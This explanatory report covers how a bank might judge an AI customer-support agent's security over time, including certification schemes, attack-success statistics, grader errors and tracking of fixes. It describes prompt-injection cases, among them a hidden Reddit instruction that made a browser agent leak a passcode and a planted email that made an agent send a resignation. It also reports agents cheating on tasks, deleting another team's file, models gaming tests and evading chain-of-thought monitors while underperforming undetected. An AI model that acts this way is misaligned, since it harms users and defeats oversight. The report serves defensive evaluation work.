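| 3 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Class A |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for 20x Classes B and C |
| Late 2026 | Planned pilot of Class D, with a formal option in early 2027 |
| 1 January 2027 | The 2026 rules become mandatory for all providers, including those with Rev5 certifications |
| 11 June 2027 | Last day for new Rev5 applications |
| 31 December 2028 | Earliest date on which existing Rev5 certifications could end |

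In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, Will (2026) reported on 3 November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to receive full Class C certification.

An agency must still decide whether to use a certified service. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) provide for agencies to use current data from the provider to make their own decisions about risk. A provider that denies an agency access to this data must notify FedRAMP within five business days. The bank could similarly ask for continuing access to the firm's results and for notice if the firm withdraws that access.

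### What the indicators miss in an AI service

FedRAMP wrote its indicators for cloud services in general. The architecture indicators in the first pilot covered network traffic, protection against denial-of-service attacks, recovery from failures and limits on how far an intruder could move through a system. In an AI service, capabilities like these help protect the serving software, the code behind the tools and the machines that store the weights. They can also help control changes to a system prompt or filter if the provider treats these as part of the service's configuration.

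The indicators do not measure how the model behaves. Perplexity's certification is therefore good evidence about the security of its cloud service, but it provides little evidence about the product's resistance to prompt injection, an obvious risk for a product that reads web pages written by strangers.

One of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. A provider could treat a new model as a change and run attacks against it before release. But the indicator does not specify which attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable, so another provider might test only that the new version starts and answers requests. An agency buying an AI service would benefit from adding its own metrics for model behaviour, each with a threshold and a measurement frequency, as in ETSI's method.

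### When a conclusion expires

A scheme for continuous assessment needs rules for cancelling old conclusions, as well as a schedule for producing new ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review slow-moving areas such as governance and incident response in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review. Configuration and the behaviour of the served model change fastest and would need constant automated monitoring. For the support firm, this might mean a yearly review of its on-call arrangements, a new attack test whenever the model changed and an hourly check that the filter was on.

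Every certification would also state its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for its conclusion to hold. These could include the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded automatically until someone had reviewed it. Defining a material change is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI system's capabilities should trigger a new review, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds for what counts as material. They also warn auditors against overreacting to small changes.

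*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) describes Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a method for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies deploying it. A register lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, a review date and the components the result depends on. The owner rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each later change as a patch, a minor change or a major one.

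The two ratings together determine what happens to a test result when the model changes. If a result depends critically on the model, a patch to the model requires someone to review the result, a minor update requires a new test, and a major change cancels the result. If the model is merely relevant, a patch has no effect, a minor update requires a review, and a major change requires a new test. While a new test is pending, the old result can support the existing deployment until a set deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority.

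Srivastava applies these rules to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A check on the server is supposed to reject refunds above a limit, whatever the model requests. Testers force 60 requests above the limit and none succeeds, which is enough to support a small pilot. A major model change then invalidates this result, but the result of a drill that did not depend on the model remains valid.

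The example also shows how much depends on the owner's ratings. If the server's check works regardless of what the model requests, a new model should not affect it, yet Srivastava lists the model as a critical dependency. One could defend this as caution, because a new model might use the refund tool in ways the old one never did. But another owner could reasonably have rated the model peripheral, and the same change would then have required only a review. An owner in a hurry also has an incentive to rate a major change as minor.

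Small changes can also add up. If the system prompt is merely relevant to a result, the firm could replace all of it through twenty patches without triggering a review. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover this and recommends that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes. R-BED's suggested intervals are only illustrative. For the most serious risks, it suggests checking warning signs daily, testing controls monthly and renewing permission to operate at least every 90 days. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

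*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that removes most of this discretion. A delivery gate is a point in software development where an automated process admits or blocks a code change. Some companies now have an AI auditor inspect the code at this point, and the gate relies on its findings. The program determines whether the evidence about the auditor itself is still current.

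The program keeps the evidence separate from the policy used to judge it. It labels each piece of evidence with the configuration that produced it, including the model, the prompt and the code repository. If any of these changes, it rejects the old evidence and reports "Inconclusive" until it has evidence for the new configuration. The organisation's policy then determines whether the gate blocks the code or lets it through with a recorded exception.

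The researchers collected 80 runs of an AI auditor called RepoAudit, half with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and half with GPT-4.1. When they switched the active model, the program withdrew the earlier model's evidence as intended. Applying a stricter policy to unchanged evidence changed the result from a pass with exceptions to a fail. Updating one result after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds, and updating 1,000 took at most 1.62 seconds, within their five-second limit.

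These times exclude running RepoAudit again, which is the slow part of recovering from an inconclusive result. The experiment used one computer and a toy benchmark, and did not measure how well RepoAudit finds bugs. It showed that software can withdraw an outdated conclusion almost immediately, but not how long a company would then wait for a new one.

| Proposal | What cancels a conclusion | What happens next | Where judgment enters |
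|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A material change to a stated condition | Flag or downgrade until review | Deciding which changes are material |
| Srivastava | A change to a listed dependency, or an expiry date | Review, retest or cancellation | Rating dependencies and changes |
| Lupo and colleagues | Any change to the recorded configuration | "Inconclusive" until new evidence arrives | Deciding whether to proceed without a conclusion |

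The best rule depends on how much work it takes to replace the evidence. The support firm can repeat its 400 automated attacks overnight, so it should discard the old result after any change, however small. It can't bring back human testers for five days every time someone edits a sentence in the system prompt. For the testers' report, Srivastava's graded response is more practical, as long as someone outside the product team rates the changes.

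All three proposals also depend on learning that a change has happened. Lupo and colleagues point out that a provider can replace a model without changing its name. If the firm's records showed no sign of the change, the old evidence would still be treated as valid.

### Checks that measure the wrong thing

An organisation that has to automate most of its checks may choose the ones that are easiest to automate, even if they have little to do with security. Both schemes carry this risk. Because ETSI admits only requirements that can yield measurements, a duty that nobody knows how to measure either gets a doubtful metric or is dropped during scoping. FedRAMP requires providers to keep reviewing how effective their staff security training is. The easiest figure to collect is the share of employees who finished the course, but this could be 100% at a company where half of them would still give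 a password to a convincing caller.

ACME's scan has the same weakness. It looks for text that looks like personal data, but whether a reply is a leak depends on who receives it. A message telling a customer that the neighbour at number 12 has missed two mortgage payments could pass because it contains no name, email address or phone number. A message confirming a customer's own email address would count against the system. A better check would compare the records used for each reply with the identity of its recipient. This is harder to build because it needs access to the tools' logs as well as the text.

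ACME's scan lacks what Brundage and colleagues call construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. They also ask for ecological validity, which means that the test resembles real use. They warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a measure that has become a target at the expense of what it was meant to represent. If the firm's engineers adjusted the filter until it blocked all 400 test messages, the attack success rate would fall to zero, but an attacker who reworded the messages might do as well as before.

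More frequent testing doesn't solve this problem, because repeating a poor check doesn't improve it. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule in R-BED and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were bad. Three precautions would help more.

The support firm could test its scanner by inserting 100 invented customer records into the agent's replies in a test environment and counting how many the scanner catches. If it caught 60, the firm's reported leak rate would probably be too low. The firm could estimate roughly how much too low if real leaks resembled the planted ones. Srivastava recommends similar drills for monitoring systems because a monitor that raises no alerts may be broken.

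Someone other than the auditee can also choose the metrics. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. ETSI gives the auditee the leading role, and an outside auditor mostly reviews the auditee's choices. The auditee knows the system best, but it also knows which measurements will make the system look good. An outside party should therefore add at least a few metrics of its own and keep the test messages secret so that nobody can tune the filter to them.

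Finally, people still need to attack the system without a script, which Brundage and colleagues consider essential for finding new kinds of failure. Once the firm adds a successful attack to the nightly automated tests, they will show whether a later change brings the weakness back.

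## Measuring resistance to attack across repeated tests

The support firm reports an attack success rate of 1.5% because six of its 400 attack messages returned someone else's records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes this rate as a standard metric for the security of AI applications. Both counts depend on decisions that testers make beforehand. If an attacker needs five messages to get the agent to release a record, the firm could count one attempt or five. If the agent confirms that a neighbour has an account but withholds the balance, testers have to decide whether the attack succeeded.

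### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. Some comparisons are between different quantities, and some of the measurements have low validity. Before comparing a March result with a June one, the firm should check that both tests used the same attacker effort, number of attempts per scenario, grader and system version.

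Attacker effort includes skill, time, tools and knowledge of the target. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, trying to make them break their rules. About one in four people (1,179) succeeded. Two firms that each hire five testers could therefore get very different results.

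A scenario is one attack goal in one setting, such as getting a stranger's balance by posing as their carer. If testers make ten attempts at each scenario, the share of scenarios they break at least once will usually be higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan counted every user message in its contest as an attempt, which gives a lower success rate than counting whole conversations.

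The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A stricter grader can lower the measured success rate even if the system stays the same.

The system version is the exact combination of model weights, system prompt, filters, tools, data sources and serving software in use. One model can have several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two as configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without its production safeguards, but left safeguards on for one of the prompt-injection tests.

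OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It publishes new scores for older models next to the new model's scores. The firm can do the same by testing its March and June versions side by side, with the same attacks and grader, if the model provider still offers the old model. It should also save the test settings. OpenAI revised some of Astra's health benchmark scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

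### Regression suites, automated attackers and people

A regression suite is a fixed set of attacks that the firm repeats to see whether an old weakness has come back. OpenAI tests new models this way, using jailbreaks it found in earlier testing periods. Because the attacks stay the same, a sustained rise in the success rate points to a change in the system or the grader.

Fresh automated attacks can find some of the weaknesses the suite misses. The firm gives an attacker model a goal, such as obtaining the balance of an invented customer. The attacker model writes a message, reads the agent's reply and revises its approach until it succeeds or uses up its budget of attempts. OpenAI tested Astra against such attackers in multi-turn conversations, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt in the budget.

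The results are harder to compare over time because the attacker model may also improve. If the success rate rises from 2% to 5% in the month the firm upgrades its attacker, the agent may be no weaker than before. Running the new attacker against the agent's previous version would show how much of the rise comes from the upgrade.

People are better at finding kinds of attack that nobody has programmed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a large public competition on Gray Swan's platform, in which participants attacked AI agents for prize money. One attacker used several messages to persuade an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records, using a tool in a way it had no authority to. The bank fears almost exactly this attack. The organisers kept adding participants' attacks to open benchmarks, so later models were tested against methods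 that people had already found.

Fixed tests used without the other two methods can make a system look more secure than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to those defences.

| Method | Possible schedule for the support agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Nightly and after every change | Misses new attacks |
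| Fresh automated attacks | Weekly and after every material change | Depends on the attacker model and its budget |
| Human red-teaming | Quarterly and before adding a powerful tool | Costs more and is hard to repeat exactly |

The quarterly interval matches the one AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, sets for technical tests. Using all three methods also helps the firm find the cause of a problem. If the nightly rate jumps, engineers should look first for a recent change to the system. If the nightly rate is steady but human testers break in easily, the suite probably lacks the kind of attack they used.

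### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose the firm runs 300 fresh attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance that all 300 attacks failed would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at a higher rate that chance would be even lower. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this bound.

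This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the others. Suppose instead that the firm used 30 scenarios and made ten attempts at each. If the agent resists someone posing as a carer once, it will probably resist the next nine slightly reworded versions, so these add less information than nine new scenarios would.

The intra-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a scenario are. At zero, the attempts are independent, and at one, all ten attempts at a scenario have the same result. With m attempts per scenario and n attempts in total, the effective sample size is:

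n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the firm's 300 attempts are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81 independent ones. Three divided by 81 gives an upper bound of about 3.7%. The firm could have shown that the agent met its 2% limit if the attempts were independent, but not with this correlation.

The firm can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every scenario had the same result. It has to take a value from earlier tests or assume the worst case, a correlation of one, which leaves only 30 independent results and an upper bound of about 10%. A better plan is to write more scenarios. With 100 scenarios, three attempts at each and the same correlation of 0.3, the effective sample is about 188 and the bound is 1.6%, for the same number of messages. Even this bound applies only to the kinds of attack the scenarios represent.

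The March report does not show that the true attack success rate was under 2%, although the firm recorded a pass. Even if all 400 attempts were independent, six successes are consistent with a true rate between about 0.6% and 3.2%.

### Comparing two versions

The firm needs a much larger test to find out whether a new version is slightly worse. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if there is one. Suppose the old version's true rate is 1%, the new version's is 2%, and the firm wants 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of attempts per version is:

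(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

The first two numbers come from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. The result is about 2,300 attempts for each version if the attempts are independent. If each version is tested on different scenarios, with ten attempts at each scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between those attempts, the number rises to about 8,600. Testing both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because an unusually hard scenario is then hard for both.

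Large changes are easier to detect. Detecting a jump from 1% to 9% takes a little over 100 attempts per version. The firm's 400 nightly attacks are therefore enough to show that a filter has stopped working, but one night's result is a poor guide to whether the filter has become slightly less effective.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the agent ended the session after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 5%, though an attacker might open more sessions. The firm should therefore test both its filter and its limits on repeated attempts.

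Real attempts are rarely independent, so the firm should measure directly how repeated attempts affect the success rate. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a system that operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78.6% at the eighth. The rise was probably slower because some attacks worked quickly while others hardly ever worked, however often the testers repeated them.

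### False alarms and the CUSUM method

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Suppose the firm runs a statistical test every week and accepts a 5% chance that each test will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

One remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from successive tests. Suppose the nightly suite has settled at a rate of 1.5%, or six successes out of 400, and the firm wants to know if the rate doubles to 3%, or 12 successes. It first calculates the number of successes that would be equally likely at either rate:

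400 × ln(0.985 / 0.97) / ln((0.03 × 0.985) / (0.015 × 0.97)) ≈ 8.7

The firm starts with a score of zero. Each night it adds the number of successful attacks, subtracts 8.7 and resets the score to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when the score passes ten. On a normal night the score usually falls or stays at zero. In this example, the rate of successful attacks doubles before the fourth night, and the score then rises by about 3.3 a night on average.

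| Night | Successes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 8.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 8.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.3 + 5 − 8.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.3 + 11 − 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 5.6 + 14 − 8.7 | 10.9 (alarm) |

With a threshold of ten, the CUSUM's false alarms are on average more than 1,000 nights apart. A simpler rule that raised an alarm on any night with 11 or more successes would give about 15 false alarms a year, but it would often detect a doubling of the success rate sooner than the CUSUM, which takes about four nights on average. If the rate jumped to 9%, the nightly suite would record about 36 successes and the CUSUM would raise an alarm the same night.

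The method needs a reliable starting rate, so the firm should collect several weeks of results before starting, and again whenever it adds attacks to the suite. This CUSUM would also be slow to detect a rise from 1.5% to just over 2%, because eight successes a night are not enough to push the score up steadily. To check whether the success rate on the suite is within its 2% limit, the firm should pool about a month of results. An alarm shows only that something has probably changed, and engineers still have to find out whether it was the model, a filter or the test.

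### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection rates in enough detail to show how much the design of a test matters.

| System and test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacks | Failures per query, on average | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
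| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | Success in 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | Success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |

Astra's two results differ by a factor of 40. In both tests, the attackers hid instructions in third-party material such as web pages or documents. For the lower figure, OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent, and averaged the results over all queries. For the higher figure, it used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public contests in early 2026, and gave the attacker up to 15 attempts at each scenario.

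The Gray Swan figure is more useful to the bank because real attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may have been unusually well prepared for the internal test. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better than its predecessor. But the contests took place months before Astra's release, and people who could study Astra itself might find attacks that work more often.

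A model's resistance to attack can depend heavily on the rest of the system. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but persistent attackers usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its newer model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark. The bank should not use that result to rank Mythos 5 against Astra unless both developers used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Such results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later.

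In Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of attack messages succeeded overall. Among the 24 ranked models, the rate varied from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants were attacking current models, so the result is a useful check on tests that use older attacks. But the low rate per message does not mean a determined attacker would usually fail, since participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average.

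### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026, with results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its staff write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results with a log of changes. Anyone can therefore compare a developer's statements with an outside test without access to the developer's records.

Press coverage focused on the benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

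With only 25 scenarios, the small gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

Nobody attacks the agent in this benchmark, so a low cheating rate is not evidence that a model resists attack. Other benchmarks in the tracker measure resistance, including one for indirect prompt injection and two for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. On the chemical benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological benchmark, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Neon's cheating rate of 8.0% was ten times Astra's, but its safeguards failed only about two to four times as often.

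Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating still matters because the same model may behave badly when more is at stake. This is plausible, but the benchmark uses ordinary tasks and does not test it. The bank would also not want an agent that closes complaint tickets without resolving them. Even so, it should look first at the prompt-injection results, and then test the firm's actual agent, whose prompt, filters and tools the tracker does not cover.

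### Errors by the grader

Many testers use a language model to grade attacks because people can't read thousands of transcripts every night. When few attacks succeed, even an accurate grader can distort the rate. Suppose four of the firm's 400 attacks succeed. If the grader catches 75% of successes, it finds three. If it also mislabels 1% of the 396 failures as successes, it adds about four more. The firm then reports about seven successes, or 1.75%, when the true rate is 1%.

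If the firm knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (share of successes caught − false-positive rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0175 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01), or about 1%. To estimate the error rates, the firm needs a set of transcripts that people have labelled carefully. The correction is unreliable if that set is small or if its attacks are unlike those in the test.

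The firm can also have a person read every transcript that the grader flags as a success, which takes little time when there are only seven. This removes false successes but doesn't find the ones the grader missed. In a NIST study of cheating by AI agents, people confirmed each successful case reported, but NIST acknowledged that its tool might have missed others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how many cases of cheating its automated monitor missed by checking it against cases that people had identified, and still treated its results as lower bounds. The firm should likewise estimate how many successes its grader missed by reading a random sample of the attacks marked as failures.

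For the support agent, a program with a simple rule would judge whether an attack succeeded more reliably than a language model would. The firm could invent customers with unusual balances, such as $4,817.23, and count an attack as successful if the balance appears in a reply, an email or any other output. The rule would miss an answer such as "a little under five thousand", so people would still need to read some of the outputs.

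An automated attacker can also create errors by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding these lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. The exact share may not apply elsewhere, because Kouremetis's employer, Dreadnode, sells security tools, and earlier audits of other data had found far less cheating.

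The same thing could happen in the firm's tests. An AI attacker might read an invented customer's balance from the test database and report that the support agent had revealed it. The firm should count a success only if its logs show that the agent revealed the balance, and should block the attacker's access to the files that hold the answers.

### Tuning to the test suite

If engineers tune the filter to the firm's 400 test messages, it may miss reworded versions of them. The engineers should still learn from successful attacks, but the firm then needs to test with different ones to estimate how well the agent would resist new attacks.

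The usual response is to withhold some attacks from the people and programs that improve the defence. OpenAI generated half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. Astra's strong results on these tests are therefore better evidence of resistance than results on familiar attacks alone, though both attackers belonged to OpenAI and may have missed the same weaknesses.

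The support firm could do this on a small scale. Suppose human testers find 200 attacks that work. The firm gives 100 to its engineers and holds back the other 100. After the engineers update the filter, none of the attacks they saw succeeds, but 12 of the others do. The firm should report 12% as the better estimate of how often this kind of attack succeeds. The gap between 0% and 12% shows how far the engineers have fitted the filter to the examples they saw. If the firm repeatedly uses the held-back attacks to choose between filters, it will tune to those as well, so it needs to replace them periodically.

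Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items are good. Testing a model that runs on someone else's machines also exposes the items. The support firm's provider, for example, receives every test message and could keep it or train on it unless the contract forbids this.

A test can also become too easy to be useful. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. The firm should also drop such tests when estimating resistance to new attacks, but it should keep the old attacks in its nightly regression suite, where a perfect score is the desired result.

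### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when it appears to be in a test, which would make the measured rate too low. OpenAI looks for this in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. If the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result, OpenAI calls this "oversight gaming".

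This check catches only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly without being detected. These adversarial tests do not establish that Astra does this in ordinary use, but they do mean that a chain of thought with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

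An attack test can still give a useful result when the model detects signs of a test, since the firm wants the model to detect hidden instructions and ignore them. The result becomes misleading when the model relies on clues that real attacks would not contain. For example, if every invented customer is called "Test User" and has an account number full of zeros, the model might refuse requests that it would grant to a real caller.

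It helps to make tests more like real use. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The support firm could also take past conversations, remove personal details, insert attacks and send them through the live service at ordinary times of day. It could add a few invented customers to the live database too. If their details leaked, the firm would know that an attack had succeeded outside any scheduled test.

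The firm should also test its record-lookup tool's account check, which works the same way whether or not the model treats the session as a test.

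## Tracking weaknesses from discovery to confirmed fix

When an attack on the support agent succeeds, the firm has to fix the weakness and retest the agent to show that the fix worked. This whole process is called remediation. The bank can use a dated record of it to judge how the firm responds to bad results, as well as how often it gets them.

### The life of one finding

Suppose an outside researcher writes to the firm on 1 June to report that the agent revealed a friend's balance. The researcher had pretended to be the friend's carer and pasted a forged letter of authority into the chat. The friend had agreed to the test.

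An engineer tries to reproduce the attack by sending the same messages 40 times to a copy of the live system, and the attack works four times. The firm rates the severity high because a stranger could read financial data. It makes one engineer responsible for the finding, as its owner, and sets a 30-day deadline. The owner can fix the weakness or ask a senior manager to accept the risk, with a written reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

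In this case the owner changes the filter, and a colleague repeats the attack on the new version. If the attack now fails, the firm adds the forged letter and some reworded versions of it to its nightly regression suite and closes the finding.

Real weaknesses can take several rounds to fix. *Agentic Browser Security* describes a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib, who wrote the paper, work for Brave, which is developing a competing browser assistant. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment, which was enough for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

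Brave reported the weakness on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On 13 August the weakness appeared to be gone, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Perplexity could have recorded a repair time of two days by counting to the first fix, or 19 days by counting to the August retest, but the weakness was not fully fixed on either date.

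### What the record should contain

An outsider can reconstruct such a history only if the firm writes down each step when it happens and never overwrites an earlier entry.

| Field | What an outsider can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Finder and date of report | Whether the firm finds its own weaknesses, and when the clock started |
| System version and access channel | Which customers the weakness affected |
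| Attack text and settings | How to repeat the attack |
| Attempts and successes before the fix | How large the retest must be |
| Severity, with every change and its reason | Whether the firm downgraded the finding, and when |
| Owner, deadline and extensions | Who was responsible, and whether the work was late |
| Type of fix and the version that includes it | What changed, and when customers received it |
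| Retest results and the tester's name | Whether the evidence supports closing the finding |
| Legitimate requests blocked before and after | What the fix cost ordinary users |
| Accepted risk, approver and expiry date | Which weaknesses remain on purpose |
| Public disclosure | Whether attackers already know the method |
| Regression test and date of closure | Whether the firm would notice the weakness returning |

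Reports from outsiders often lack details that developers need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Only two record whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although the organisations that receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

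### Why fixing a model differs from patching software

A programmer can often read and check the repair for a flaw in ordinary code. In August 2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for AI agents. A crafted prompt could switch off the step that asks a person for consent, and the agent would then run an attacker's code. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 removes the flaw.

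The forged letter works because the model sometimes treats it as genuine, and no single line of code is at fault. The firm could train a filter to recognise such letters, add a warning to the system prompt, restrict the record-lookup tool or ask the provider to retrain the model. Only restricting the tool could close this route completely, while the other three would make the attack less likely to work.

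Developers combine several kinds of fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI about safeguards against biological misuse. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, while others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden material.

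The same publication describes a much faster repair. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent and found two software vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a prompt injection into an attack that worked about half the time. The attack would have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack needed the software vulnerabilities as well as the prompt injection, so repairing the software alone may have been enough to stop it.

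Training usually leaves some of the weakness in place. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports on attacks that imitate a model's own chain of thought to make it follow an outsider's instructions. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fix can also block legitimate use. The firm's new filter might reject carers with genuine letters. If the agent blocked two of 200 genuine enquiries before the change and 14 afterwards, the firm has made it safer partly by making it less useful. OpenAI checked for this when it trained GPT-5.6, and found that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it did not refuse legitimate requests by default.

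Later updates can make a system easier to attack again. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran attacks on successive versions of Google's Gemini model from early 2024 and occasionally found that a version better at following instructions was also easier to attack. This is one more reason to keep the forged letter in the nightly suite.

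### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI routinely finds and fixes weaknesses in the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that develops attacks by testing them on a simulated agent, with access to the agent's reasoning that outside attackers don't have. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the successful attacks and uses the same attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

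In one example, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI released a retrained agent and stronger safeguards in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the agent now detects this email and asks the user what to do.

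OpenAI did not publish the attack's success rate before and after the update, or the number of days between discovery and release, so outsiders can see that the process produces fixes but can't measure how fast it is or how well the fixes work. OpenAI expects the work to continue for years. Google expects the same for its office software. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

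### How many clean retries are enough

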